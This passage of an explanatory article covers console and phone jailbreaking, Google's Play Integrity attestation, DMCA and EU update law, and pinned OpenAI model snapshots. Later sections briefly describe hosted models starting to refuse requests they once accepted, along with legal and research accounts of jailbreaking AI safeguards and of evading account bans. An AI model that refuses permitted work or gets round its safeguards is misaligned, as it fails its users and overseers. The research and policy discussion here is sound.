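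The evidence is better for fail0verflow. GameSpot's *PS3 hackers make breakthroughs* reports that one of its members, pytey, told the BBC that the slim model had drawn hackers' attention to the console and that the April update had antagonised them. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* also reports that the group gave the removal as its motive. According to The Escapist, the group said in its talk that hackers would have been happy to tinker with Linux if Sony had left OtherOS alone. Hackers accused of helping pirates have reason to claim a more sympathetic motive, but these hackers had also created the Wii's homebrew channel, so they had not invented their interest in running their own software as an excuse.

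In 2007 Steil compared twelve devices, most of which hackers had broken into within a year. The Wii lasted a month and the Xbox 360 a year. Only the PlayStation 3 was still listed as unbroken, and Steil thought this was because people who wanted Linux already had it. He later suggested that the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

A single console is little evidence for that, and its long resistance to hacking may have another explanation. Hotz praised Sony for including all its protections from the start, whereas Apple had added the iPhone's gradually and let hackers learn from each earlier version. Several of Steil's readers also objected that piracy was the real motive for most console hacks. One doubted that a company could have developed PSJailbreak in the four months after the April update. Another replied that if people had wanted only copied games, they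 would have stopped once they had PSJailbreak, yet they were still working to bring OtherOS back.

The main alternative explanation is that Sony made a serious mistake in how it signed software, which let outsiders work out its secret key whatever their motive. That mistake explains how the hackers succeeded, but the removal may still help explain why they tried when they did. A reader of Schneier's *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (2011) took this view, suggesting that Sony might have delayed the break by treating its customers with more respect. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because although the removal probably brought skilled people to the console sooner, Hotz was already attacking it while millions of consoles still had OtherOS, and sellers of devices for running copied games had their own reasons to try.

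### Sony's lawsuit against Hotz

Hotz published the master key four days after fail0verflow's talk, with a note inviting console makers to contact him if they wanted their next product to be secure (SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reproduces the note). Sony sued him and asked the court for an immediate order against him under the US law on bypassing copy protection and under the computer misuse law, which PlayStation owners were also invoking against Sony.

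The court ordered Hotz to take down what he had posted and hand over his entire hard drives. The judge dropped a demand that he retrieve the information from other people online. His lawyer had said this might be impossible because the information had already spread across the internet. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Sony also sought information from Google, Twitter, PayPal, YouTube and the company that hosted his website.

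Sony and Hotz settled on 31 March 2011, before the court had decided whether it had jurisdiction over him. In the joint statement, Sony's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), Hotz accepted a permanent injunction but denied any wrongdoing, and said he had never meant to make piracy easier. The injunction restrained Hotz, but other people still had copies of the key.

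## Online services that admit only current or certified devices

Sony could keep PlayStation 3s with outdated software off its network because its servers decided which consoles to admit. The same method works for any service that a device has to contact, such as a bank or an app that unlocks a car. But the server first has to determine what software the device is running, and the owner may want to hide that.

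### Asking, searching and attesting

A service can check whether a device is current most simply by having it send its version number, which the server compares with a minimum. This detects devices that haven't been updated, but anyone who has modified the software can make it send a different number.

A service can also check a device for signs of modification. Google's SafetyNet did this on Android phones for banking and other apps. It looked for programs that give a user full control of the phone, an unlocked bootloader or a replacement operating system, according to *Vronicle* (2021), a paper on proving where videos come from. The checks ran inside the operating system they were inspecting, so people could defeat them with a modification tool called Magisk.

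Attestation is much harder to fake because it relies on a secret key that the operating system cannot read. A protected part of the phone's hardware holds the key and uses it to sign a statement about which system the phone started and whether the bootloader was locked. A modified system can withhold this statement but can't forge one without the key. Google moved SafetyNet towards such checks and then replaced it with Play Integrity. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) dates the announcement of the replacement to 2022 and SafetyNet's shutdown to January 2025.

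### How an app gets a verdict

An app that uses Play Integrity receives Google's judgement of the phone, called a verdict. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) sets out the exchange for SafetyNet, and the original type of Play Integrity request follows much the same steps. For a banking app they are:

1. The bank's server generates a nonce and sends it to the app.
2. The app passes the nonce to Google's software on the phone and asks for a verdict.
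3. Google's software collects evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's server.
4. Google's server assesses the evidence and returns a signed verdict that includes the nonce.
5. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which checks the signature and the nonce and decides what the customer may do.

The nonce prevents replays, as it does in Apple's tickets. These requests take a few seconds, so Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends them only for rare, valuable actions. A newer type takes a few hundred milliseconds and can include a fingerprint of the action. Suppose Ana uses her banking app to send €500 to her landlord. The app calculates a fingerprint from the amount and the account number, and the verdict includes that fingerprint. If malware changes the account number on the way to the bank, the bank's server calculates a different fingerprint and can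 reject the payment.

Besides describing the phone, a verdict shows whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google recognises and whether the user got it from Google Play. Developers can ask for further information, such as whether another app could be recording the screen.

### The labels and the one-year rule

Google gives a phone up to three labels, one for each set of conditions it meets. The conditions became stricter for phones with Android 13 or later. This table is based on Google's overview and its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

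| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device that supports attestation; the bootloader may be unlocked and the system uncertified | Passes basic checks |
| Device | A certified device with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's certified system, as attested by the hardware | A certified device; Google uses software checks if the hardware cannot attest |
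| Strong | Everything required for the device label, plus security updates within the last year | Attestation by the hardware, with no rule on updates |

Google (2024) announced the rule on updates in December 2024, and it applied to all apps from May 2025. The current wording requires "security updates in the last year for all partitions of the device", which includes Android itself and the parts supplied by the phone's maker. Google says the condition might change.

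Google intended the rule for banks, governments and companies with sensitive features such as money transfers. In its announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *You can now check whether a device has a recent security update*, Google recommends that apps have a fallback for users without the strong label. It also publishes sample code for developers who would rather keep the old definition.

Google, which made the rule, estimated that it would reduce strong responses by about 14.5% on average across apps, while the new hardware requirement would reduce device responses by only 0.4%. Many phones with fairly recent versions of Android had therefore probably gone a year without a full set of security updates. The estimates do not distinguish owners who had refused updates from owners whose phone makers had stopped providing them.

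A year is also a long time to leave a phone unpatched. *Aftershock* (2026), a paper on attacks against Android's kernel, explains that fixes become public in the main Linux project before they pass through Google's versions to phones, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaws before phones are patched. A phone last updated eleven months ago still gets the strong label, despite the fixes that have become public since then.

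### One bank and four phones

Suppose four customers open the same banking app. One uses GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android that focuses on security and privacy and runs on Google's Pixel phones.

| Customer's phone | Labels | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Current Android, updated last month | Basic, device, strong | Certified system, updated within a year |
| Android 14, last updated 18 months ago | Basic, device | Certified system, no recent update |
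| Android 12, last updated four years ago | All three, if its hardware can attest | Certified system; nothing about updates |
| GrapheneOS, updated last month | Basic | A physical Android device; nothing about the system |

If the bank requires the strong label, it admits the phone with the oldest software and rejects the one running an up-to-date GrapheneOS. Google's overview ranks a strong label on a phone running a version before Android 13 no higher than a device label on a newer phone. Apps can check which version of Android a phone runs, so the bank can avoid admitting the old phone by checking the version as well as the label.

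The bank can't solve the GrapheneOS customer's problem in the same way. The forum guide *App compatibility with GrapheneOS* explains that the system gets only the basic label because Google hasn't certified it. A phone on which a criminal has unlocked the bootloader and installed spying software can also get the basic label alone, so the bank can't use these labels to tell the two phones apart.

Google advises developers not to refuse customers outright when their devices fail its Play Integrity checks. It suggests responses such as lower limits or an extra test before a sensitive action. The Dutch bank ASN seems to restrict some payments without locking customers out of its app. According to user reports collected in *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), the app has intermittently blocked payments through the European system Wero on GrapheneOS since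 mid-October, but a user of the sister bank's version could still open it and see accounts.

Losing a feature may give the customer with Android 14 a reason to update. Google (2025) describes a dialog that an app can show to guide a user back to the strong label, but it only helps if an update exists. If the maker no longer updates the phone, the owner could get newer operating system fixes by installing an alternative such as LineageOS, which supports many older models. The phone would then lose the device label too.

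### Leaked keys and borrowed verdicts

Attestation is reliable only while the signing keys stay secret. Makers of phones with Android 8 or later had to install a key from Google at the factory, and each batch of phones shared one key. Anyone who obtains such a key can sign false statements that a modified phone, or a program imitating a phone, is certified. Google (2019) lists accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker as reasons to revoke a key. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, Google publishes a list of revoked keys, and services are supposed to reject any statement signed with one.

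Revocation can hurt people who did nothing wrong, because every phone with the leaked key loses its ability to attest. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* describes the intended solution, which is for phones to get their attestation credentials over the internet instead of keeping a permanent set from the factory. When a phone's hardware evidence is unavailable, Google now also issues temporary verdicts based on other evidence, and it tells developers to prepare their servers for revoked keys.

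Attackers can also obtain a passing verdict without stealing a key, by running the check on a genuine, certified phone and sending the result to a bot on another machine. Google says large-scale abusers commonly do this. Google lets apps see how many verdicts a device has requested in the past hour, which exposes a phone that supplies many bots but probably not one that does so only occasionally. It also warns developers not to store verdicts for later use, because stored verdicts are easier to reuse elsewhere.

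### Does certification measure security?

GrapheneOS accepts attestation in principle but complains that Google grants its labels on the basis of a business relationship. A certified phone has to pass hundreds of compatibility tests, follow Android's security model and ship with Google's own anti-malware suite. GrapheneOS does not license Google's package of apps and services, so it can't qualify however secure it is.

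GrapheneOS proposes that apps directly use the attestation built into Android, and its *Attestation compatibility guide* describes how. The phone's hardware creates a key for the app and issues a certificate that records the app's identity, the date of the phone's last security update and the key that signed the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints of its signing keys so that a bank can add them to its list of accepted systems. The bank can also check the update date and set a stricter limit than Google's one year.

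Some services reply that this wouldn't be enough. In a letter that a user posted, EPI, the company behind Wero, argued that Android's attestation can show that a key was created in protected hardware but not that the app and operating system are intact. Google's documentation contradicts EPI about the operating system, describing the same feature as a strong signal of "hardware-backed boot integrity" that any developer can use. EPI has a stronger case if it means that Play Integrity offers more, because Google combines attestation with other evidence and saves developers from having to check certificates themselves.

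A service that admits GrapheneOS phones has to verify a chain of certificates leading to one of Google's root certificates, check for revoked keys and add fingerprints when GrapheneOS supports new phones. In 2026 it also had to accept a new root, which phones with remote key provisioning used exclusively from 10 April, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. For a small bank with few GrapheneOS customers, this work may be a better reason to refuse them than the security argument.

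Other companies have given less detailed replies. Consumer Rights Wiki records that Volkswagen told owners its app, which controls functions of their cars, does not support alternative versions of Android because it relies on "certified Android standards". ASN's support staff wrote that alternative systems bypass or replace built-in protections, but that the bank was looking into supporting them. Horne (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* that the GrapheneOS project accuses Revolut, a financial app, of searching specifically for signs of GrapheneOS while supporting Android 9, which dates from 2018. Revolut declined to comment.

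Google responds that Play Integrity "does not block access to any functionality itself" and that developers decide what to do with a verdict. This is true of ASN and Volkswagen, but Google itself develops Google Wallet, and its support pages confirm that phones with alternative systems can't use Wallet for contactless payments. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes GrapheneOS calling this a "phony security check" that admits phones with no patches for over a decade. The claim is plausible, since Play Integrity works on phones with Android 6, released in 2015, and has no update rule for versions before Android 13.

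GrapheneOS also says that it is far more secure than Google's own Pixel software, but few independent measurements exist. Luques, Mazzocca and colleagues (2026), in *The Clone Strikes Back*, searched 14 customised versions of Android for known flaws, found 332 instances and reported 15 missing patches in GrapheneOS. GrapheneOS rejected the study, pointing out that Google had funded it and employed one of its authors. Final (2026) raised a more useful objection, noting that GrapheneOS's founder had discovered one of the supposedly unpatched flaws in 2015. That casts doubt on the method but doesn't settle the other 14 cases. Even if all 15 were right, we could conclude little about certification without the same count for phones that Google certifies.

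The study's count of missing patches doesn't make the label a reliable measure of security either, because Google's rules allow a certified phone to run years-old software and exclude an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone whatever its condition. The label is better evidence that a phone runs software Google has approved, which still helps a bank exclude many tampered phones.

F-Droid, which runs an app store for free software, sent a representative to the European Commission's workshops on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that regulates the largest platforms. In *EC DMA compliance workshops* (2025), F-Droid accuses Google of using security concerns to steer people towards its own products, though the main example is warning screens about other apps, not Play Integrity. A GrapheneOS user did complain to the Commission about Play Integrity. In its reply, posted as *I complained to the European Comission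 Digital Markets Act Team*, the Commission said it would take the information into account in its work but promised no action.

Changing who runs the checks would not necessarily end the dispute. Johannsen (2026) reports in *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment* that the makers of several Google-free phone systems, including Volla and Murena, announced their own attestation standard in March 2026. GrapheneOS called that anti-competitive too, arguing that the companies had built a central system that approves their own products and shuts out others.

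### Bans on the console networks

Console makers block both outdated and banned consoles from their online services. Updating the firmware can restore an outdated console's access, but it does not lift a ban, which applies to the particular console.

Microsoft banned a large number of modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live in November 2009. Press estimates ran as high as a million. Many of the consoles had disc drives altered to accept copied games. A banned console could still play games offline, and its owner could use the same account on another Xbox. Because the ban applied to the console, it also affected anyone who unknowingly bought a banned one second-hand.

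Nintendo can also recognise an individual Switch because each console has its own certificate for connecting to the company's servers. In May 2025, a month before the Switch 2 went on sale, Nintendo made more than 100 edits to its user agreement, according to Android Authority's *Nintendo warns it may brick your Switch* (2025). The new American wording allows Nintendo to make a console "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if its owner bypasses the protections (Fortune, 2025). PC Gamer reports that the forbidden acts include copying, modifying and reverse engineering, and that the 2021 agreement did not threaten to disable the console. TechRadar found milder wording in the British version and suggested that "in part" might mean the loss of online services.

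Nintendo separately warns in its console licence that an update may leave a modified console permanently unusable. That clause covers damage from an update, while the 2025 agreement lets Nintendo disable a console as a penalty.

In June 2025, soon after the Switch 2 launched, owners who had used the MIG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copies of many games, reported that Nintendo had banned their consoles from its online services. They could no longer play online, use the shop or download games, but their consoles still ran games from ordinary cartridges. Some Switch 2 games come on a card that holds only a key for downloading the game, so a banned console can play fewer games than an unbanned one that stays offline.

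Bans can also affect the wrong person. One Switch 2 owner reported losing access after playing second-hand cartridges that a previous owner had presumably copied. Nintendo restored access after the buyer showed proof of purchase.

### Where the method has no hold

Someone who plays only from cartridges can ignore an online ban, and an old phone that fails Google's checks can still make calls and open websites. A bank that blocks the phone reduces its own risk, but the flaws in the phone's software remain, and a malicious website can still exploit them.

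A service's refusal puts more pressure on owners who have fewer alternatives. According to Keverenge, GrapheneOS users can make contactless payments with Curve Pay in much of Europe and with PayPal in Germany. Users in North America, who make up about 35% of the total, have few such options and may have to carry a bank card.

Government services are harder to do without. The Android app for the EU's Digital Identity Wallet uses Play Integrity, and in February 2025 users asked its developers to remove the requirement. They reported that it shut people using GrapheneOS, LineageOS or older phones out of their digital documents.

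## The law on jailbreaking and on mandatory updates

Banks and console networks can refuse a modified device, but they cannot forbid its owner to modify it. United States copyright law, however, bans people from breaking the digital locks on software, with exceptions that officials review every three years. Newer European Union laws govern how makers supply updates and how much choice they must leave the owner.

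### The act and the tools

Sony's case against Hotz relied partly on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998. It protects the locks that copyright owners put on their works. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the checks that keep a phone from running unapproved software can count as locks. The text of the section, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans both the act of breaking a lock and the supply of tools:

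- **The act.** Nobody may circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. This includes decrypting the work, or bypassing or disabling the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.
- **The tools.** Nobody may make, import or supply a product or service for this purpose. The ban applies if the supplier designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. A parallel ban covers tools that defeat locks on copying.

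Phone owners can violate the first ban even if they only want their own phone to run a program they wrote. Congress therefore let the Librarian of Congress grant three-year exemptions. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects evidence and recommends which to grant. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban will probably hinder lawful uses during those three years.

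The IT Law Wiki's *DMCA Exemptions to the Prohibition on Circumvention* points out that people who make or distribute circumvention technology can't use an exemption as a defence. An owner may therefore be free to jailbreak a phone while the developer of the jailbreak is breaking the law. Few owners can write their own exploit, so most depend on somebody who takes that legal risk. In 2022 a US judge sentenced Gary Bowser of Team Xecuter, a group that made modification chips, to 40 months in prison.

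A permanent exception for reverse engineering may give some jailbreak developers a defence. It lets people develop and share tools needed to make an independently written program work with other programs, as long as this doesn't infringe copyright.

An exemption also imposes no duty on the maker. Apple can fix the flaw that a jailbreak relies on and stop signing the version that contains it, leaving owners legally allowed to jailbreak their devices but unable to do so.

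### Why phones and consoles differ

In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, won an exemption for jailbreaking phones. Apple had opposed it, arguing that jailbreaking an iPhone infringes Apple's copyright by modifying its software. Marybeth Peters, then the Register, thought the modification was probably fair use, which needs no permission. A typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million. Peters thought Apple was protecting its business model rather than the value of its copyrighted software.

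Her successor, Maria Pallante, recommended renewing the exemption in 2012 but refused to extend it to tablets because supporters had not defined them well enough to exclude e-book readers, handheld consoles and laptops. Officials added tablets in 2015 by describing the kind of device covered. The current exemption (Federal Register, 2024) covers smartphones and portable devices that run a mobile operating system and a wide variety of programs. It excludes devices designed mainly for one type of media, such as handheld consoles.

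Pallante also refused an exemption for consoles in 2012. She found that a console's locks protect the games as well as the firmware, and that breaking the locks let people play copied games. Supporters of the exemption wanted to run Linux and homebrew, but she was not convinced that this was fair use or that they needed a console to do it.

Officials have since allowed two narrow exceptions. Libraries, archives and museums may break a console's locks to preserve games that meet certain conditions. Since 2021, owners may also break the locks to repair or replace the disc drive, provided they restore the locks afterwards. This repair exemption does not help Switch owners because the console has no disc drive.

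PSJailbreak is good evidence for Pallante's concern about piracy, since it opened the PlayStation 3 to copied games as well as homebrew. But jailbroken phones can run copied apps too, so the phone exemption covers only lawfully obtained software. Smart televisions are a closer comparison, since people use them mainly to watch other companies' films. Officials exempted them on condition that the owner isn't trying to gain unauthorised access to other works. They could attach the same condition to consoles, although it would be hard to enforce in people's homes. A console exemption would not have legalised PSJailbreak or modification chips, because the ban on tools would still apply.

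The argument that people can run Linux on another computer is weaker, because officials exempted the iPhone even though someone who wants apps that Apple forbids can buy an Android phone. Only piracy can therefore justify the difference in treatment, and that justification depends on how much more piracy an exemption would cause when the tools are already illegal and widely available.

By 2024, nobody opposed renewing the phone exemption or the matching exemptions for smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, according to the Federal Register.

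### The request to exempt AI research

The 2024 review also considered whether researchers should be free to bypass the safeguards of AI systems to test them for bias, sexual content, copyright infringement and other harmful output. An exemption for security research already existed, but researchers feared it didn't cover problems other than security flaws. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. Trade groups for the film, music and software industries objected, partly because the proposed wording might cover any device with AI in it, including Blu-ray players.

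Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, narrowed the request to generative models that a provider hosts. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research probably did not infringe copyright but recommended refusing the exemption, because she thought section 1201 wasn't what stood in the researchers' way. She considered three obstacles they had described:

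- **Accounts.** Providers suspend researchers, who then open new accounts. Most district courts have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person has no permission to use it.
- **Rate limits.** Providers limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers who pause between requests are complying with the limit. The limit also requires users to hold back, whereas an access control in the legal sense requires them to supply something, such as a password.
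- **Safeguards on content.** Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, add hidden instructions and filter what goes in and out. An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through, so in Perlmutter's view these safeguards do not control access to a work.

She distinguished jailbreaking a model from jailbreaking a phone, which gives access to the operating system. Nothing in the evidence suggested that an AI system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt.

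Two of the researchers' own examples supported her. The image service Midjourney twice banned an author who was studying how it reproduced copyrighted pictures, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Another group left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. Both companies were controlling access to their own services, and an exemption from copyright law would not have stopped them from closing accounts.

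The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency the Register must consult, favoured an exemption. It agreed that section 1201 does not cover most of this research, but thought that it might cover certain prompts and that fear of the law was discouraging academics. Perlmutter's argument is convincing on suspended accounts but less convincing on academics' fear of the law. Her reading of the law does not bind the courts, so a cautious researcher still lacks the protection an exemption would have given. Her refusal also leaves open how the law treats safeguards on a model that researchers run on their own computers.

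### The review now under way

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next review in June 2026 and received 43 petitions for renewal, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October it announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which has to go through the full process again. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists petitions covering phone and tablet jailbreaking and console jailbreaking for preservation, so both exemptions will probably continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

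The Office also has 25 petitions for new or wider exemptions, which it has grouped into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that these include two classes on video games, a broad one on repair, and one on jailbreaking smart televisions to remove software that recognises what people are watching. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027.

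Congress may change who makes these decisions. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee. The EFF objects that this would make the Office more political (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*).

### Saving a signature, going back and jailbreaking

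Suppose Ana, who lives in the United States, saves Apple's signature for an older version of iOS. After the signing window closes, she restores that version, jailbreaks the phone and installs an app that Apple doesn't allow. The table shows how section 1201 applies to each step.

| What Ana does | Is it circumvention? | Does an exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the signature | Probably not, since Apple's server gives it to her on request | She doesn't need one |
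| Restores the older version | Unsettled | Perhaps, depending on her purpose |
| Jailbreaks the phone to run an app she obtained lawfully | Probably | Yes |
| Jailbreaks it to run a copied app | Probably | No |
| Publishes the program she used | The ban on tools may apply | No, though the reverse-engineering exception might help |

The password cases support an argument that restoring the older version is lawful, because Ana's signature is as genuine as a borrowed password. The argument is strongest for the SHSH blobs used before 2011, which she only had to present to the phone, and weaker for later versions, where she also has to get round the nonce. One of the courts that the U.S. Copyright Office cites held that circumvention requires "some manipulation of the technological measure", and getting round the nonce seems to fit that description. The nonce may therefore have improved Apple's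 legal position as well as its security.

If the restore is circumvention, the phone exemption applies only if Ana's sole purpose is to make lawfully obtained apps work with the phone's software, or to remove software. Going back to a version she can jailbreak is arguably a step towards running such an app.

An owner who only wants to get rid of Liquid Glass has a harder case, because no app is involved. They could argue that they are removing iOS 26. If the update slowed the phone, they could try the repair exemption, which covers restoring a device to working order "in accordance with its original specifications". Apple would reply that the newer version is an authorised change to those specifications. No court appears to have decided either point.

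### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of most products that contain software or connect to a network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products put on the market before then are largely exempt unless their maker later modifies them substantially. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began earlier, on 11 September 2026.

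The Act favours automatic updates but lets users refuse them. Makers must ensure that security updates can fix flaws, including, "where applicable", through automatic updates that are on by default. These must have "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and let users postpone an update temporarily. But the Act does not generally ban makers from withholding an online service from people who opt out, as Sony did to PlayStation 3 owners who refused the update that removed Linux.

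A second requirement is that, "where technically feasible, new security updates shall be provided separately from functionality updates." The preamble explains that users should not have to install new features solely to get the latest security fixes. Owners who stayed on iOS 18 had this complaint, and Apple's separate patch for them in April 2026 is good evidence that separation was feasible.

Even so, the Act might not have helped them. Article 13(10) lets a maker that has released substantially modified versions of a software product fix flaws only in the latest one, provided users of earlier versions can get it free of charge and without extra spending on hardware or software. iPhone 12 owners can install iOS 26 for free, so Apple could argue that it owes them no further iOS 18 fixes. In that case, the duty to separate updates would protect owners only until a new major version came out.

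Under the preamble, if an older phone can't run the latest operating system, its maker should keep fixing the newest version the phone can run until the support period ends. That period normally has to last at least five years. Apple already does something similar for the iPhone XS and XR.

The Act does not require makers to let anyone reinstall an old version. It allows them to keep public archives of old software if they warn users of the risks. It also requires products to protect their programs against changes "not authorised by the user". That wording gives makers good reason to stop a thief or a remote attacker from rolling back a phone, but less reason to stop the phone's owner.

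### Consumer law and the rules for phones

Two EU directives on consumer contracts have applied since January 2022. The one on the sale of goods requires the seller of a phone or console to make sure that the buyer receives the updates needed to keep it working as promised, for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. Buyers are free to refuse an update, but if the seller has explained the consequences and the buyer doesn't install it within a reasonable time, the seller is not liable for defects that result solely from the missing update.

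The other directive covers digital content and services that a company supplies separately from a device, such as a subscription. The company may make changes beyond what is needed to keep the service as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the company explains the change clearly. If a change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer has 30 days to end the contract. The consumer loses this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. This gives companies a reason to let people stay on an old version. However, firmware that comes with a phone or console normally falls under the directive on goods, which has no equivalent rule.

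Newer rules against unfair commercial practices have applied since 27 September 2026. Under them, a company may not hide that an update will make a product work less well, or present an update as necessary when it only improves features. The first rule would help an owner whose phone slows down after an update, if they could show that the company knew it would. The second does little to stop companies from bundling a redesign with security fixes, because such an update does more than improve features.

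EU ecodesign rules have also applied to phones and tablets since 20 June 2025. If makers provide operating system updates, they must offer them free for every unit of a model until at least five years after they stop selling it. They must deliver security fixes within four months, and new features within six, of their release for the underlying system or for another product of the same brand. This could reduce the number of phones that fail Google's one-year test because their makers have abandoned them. However, these duties depend on the maker providing updates, so a maker that provides none could argue that it owes none.

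The same rules limit how a maker can pressure owners who refuse an update. An update must not worsen a phone's declared performance, such as battery life, without the owner's explicit consent, and refusing the update must not change the phone's performance.

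## Dated model versions in the OpenAI API and their shutdown dates

A phone owner can refuse an update because the old version is already on the phone, but companies that build software on OpenAI's models have no copy of them. Their programs send each request to OpenAI's API, the interface that outside software uses to reach the models, and OpenAI decides which versions are available there. It normally announces a version's shutdown date months in advance.

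### Snapshots and aliases

In every API request, the developer names a model, using either a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 or an alias such as gpt-5. OpenAI chooses which snapshot an alias points to and can change it, so a developer who wants the same version every time names the snapshot.

An alias stops working when its snapshot is shut down, unless OpenAI points the alias to another model. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 shut down. Another developer replied that the short name was only a pointer to the dated model. OpenAI now lists both names with the same shutdown date.

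OpenAI rarely changes which snapshot some aliases point to. According to the same reply, gpt-5 still pointed to the original August 2025 snapshot, because OpenAI had given later versions their own names, such as GPT-5.1. The alias gpt-4o pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, although there was a newer one from November. Names such as chatgpt-4o-latest are less predictable, since OpenAI uses them for whatever version currently runs in ChatGPT.

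Developers pin a dated version because they have tested their software with it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software libraries, where a developer sees a new version number and tests that version before deciding whether to adopt it. The provider of a hosted model can change the model, its safety rules or its servers without changing the model's name. The developer may notice only when the model starts refusing requests it used to accept, or returns output that the next program can't read.

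### How much GPT-4 changed in three months

For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
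| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Wrote code that passed once surrounding text was gone | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Answered sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered sensitive questions after a model jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

The code results show why developers pin a dated model version. The June version of GPT-4 was better at programming than the earlier one, but it put formatting marks around its code even though the prompt asked for code only. A program that ran the answer directly would have failed much more often after the switch.

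The prime-number test is a less clear measure of ability. In June, GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which is enough to score about 50% because half the numbers in the test were prime. The March version had worked through the problem step by step when the prompt told it to, while the June version mostly gave a one-word answer, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. A developer who relied on that prompt would still have had to rewrite it.

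A model's answers vary somewhat even when its version stays the same. When researchers put the same opinion questions twice to each of two GPT-3.5 snapshots, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed. The share of questions on which GPT-4 gave an opinion fell from 97.6% in the March version to 22.1% in the June version.

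OpenAI publicly identified these as different snapshots, so the study does not show that the company secretly changed a pinned model. Nobody can now repeat the study through the standard API, because OpenAI has shut down all four snapshots.

### Whether a pinned model stays the same

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for undisclosed changes to models whose names stayed the same. Some APIs return the model's probabilities for candidates for the next token, a small piece of text. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token and recorded these probabilities. Because the probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large shifts. Monitoring one model this way costs about 14 cents a year at the prices they used.

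The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, where there would have been about six at the average rate for all providers. One of the unchanged models was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which they followed from June to December 2025. On Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which also hosts OpenAI's models, they found two changes among four services, including one to GPT-4o.

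The method cannot distinguish changes to the model from changes to the software or hardware that runs it. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Most of the changes affected open-weight models, so an open model can also vary when someone else hosts it.

Evidence from 2026 is less reassuring, though weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o evaluated AI agents that adapt to its judgements. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, but the effect was exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". It might be right, but a fault in the experiment could also produce exactly zero in every run, and nobody seems to have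 checked the snapshot independently.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a hosted model that used its reasoning mode in 59% of runs in June, but in every run of a later test with settings meant to reproduce the first. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because developers can't pin the software that serves the model. It recommends that researchers record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

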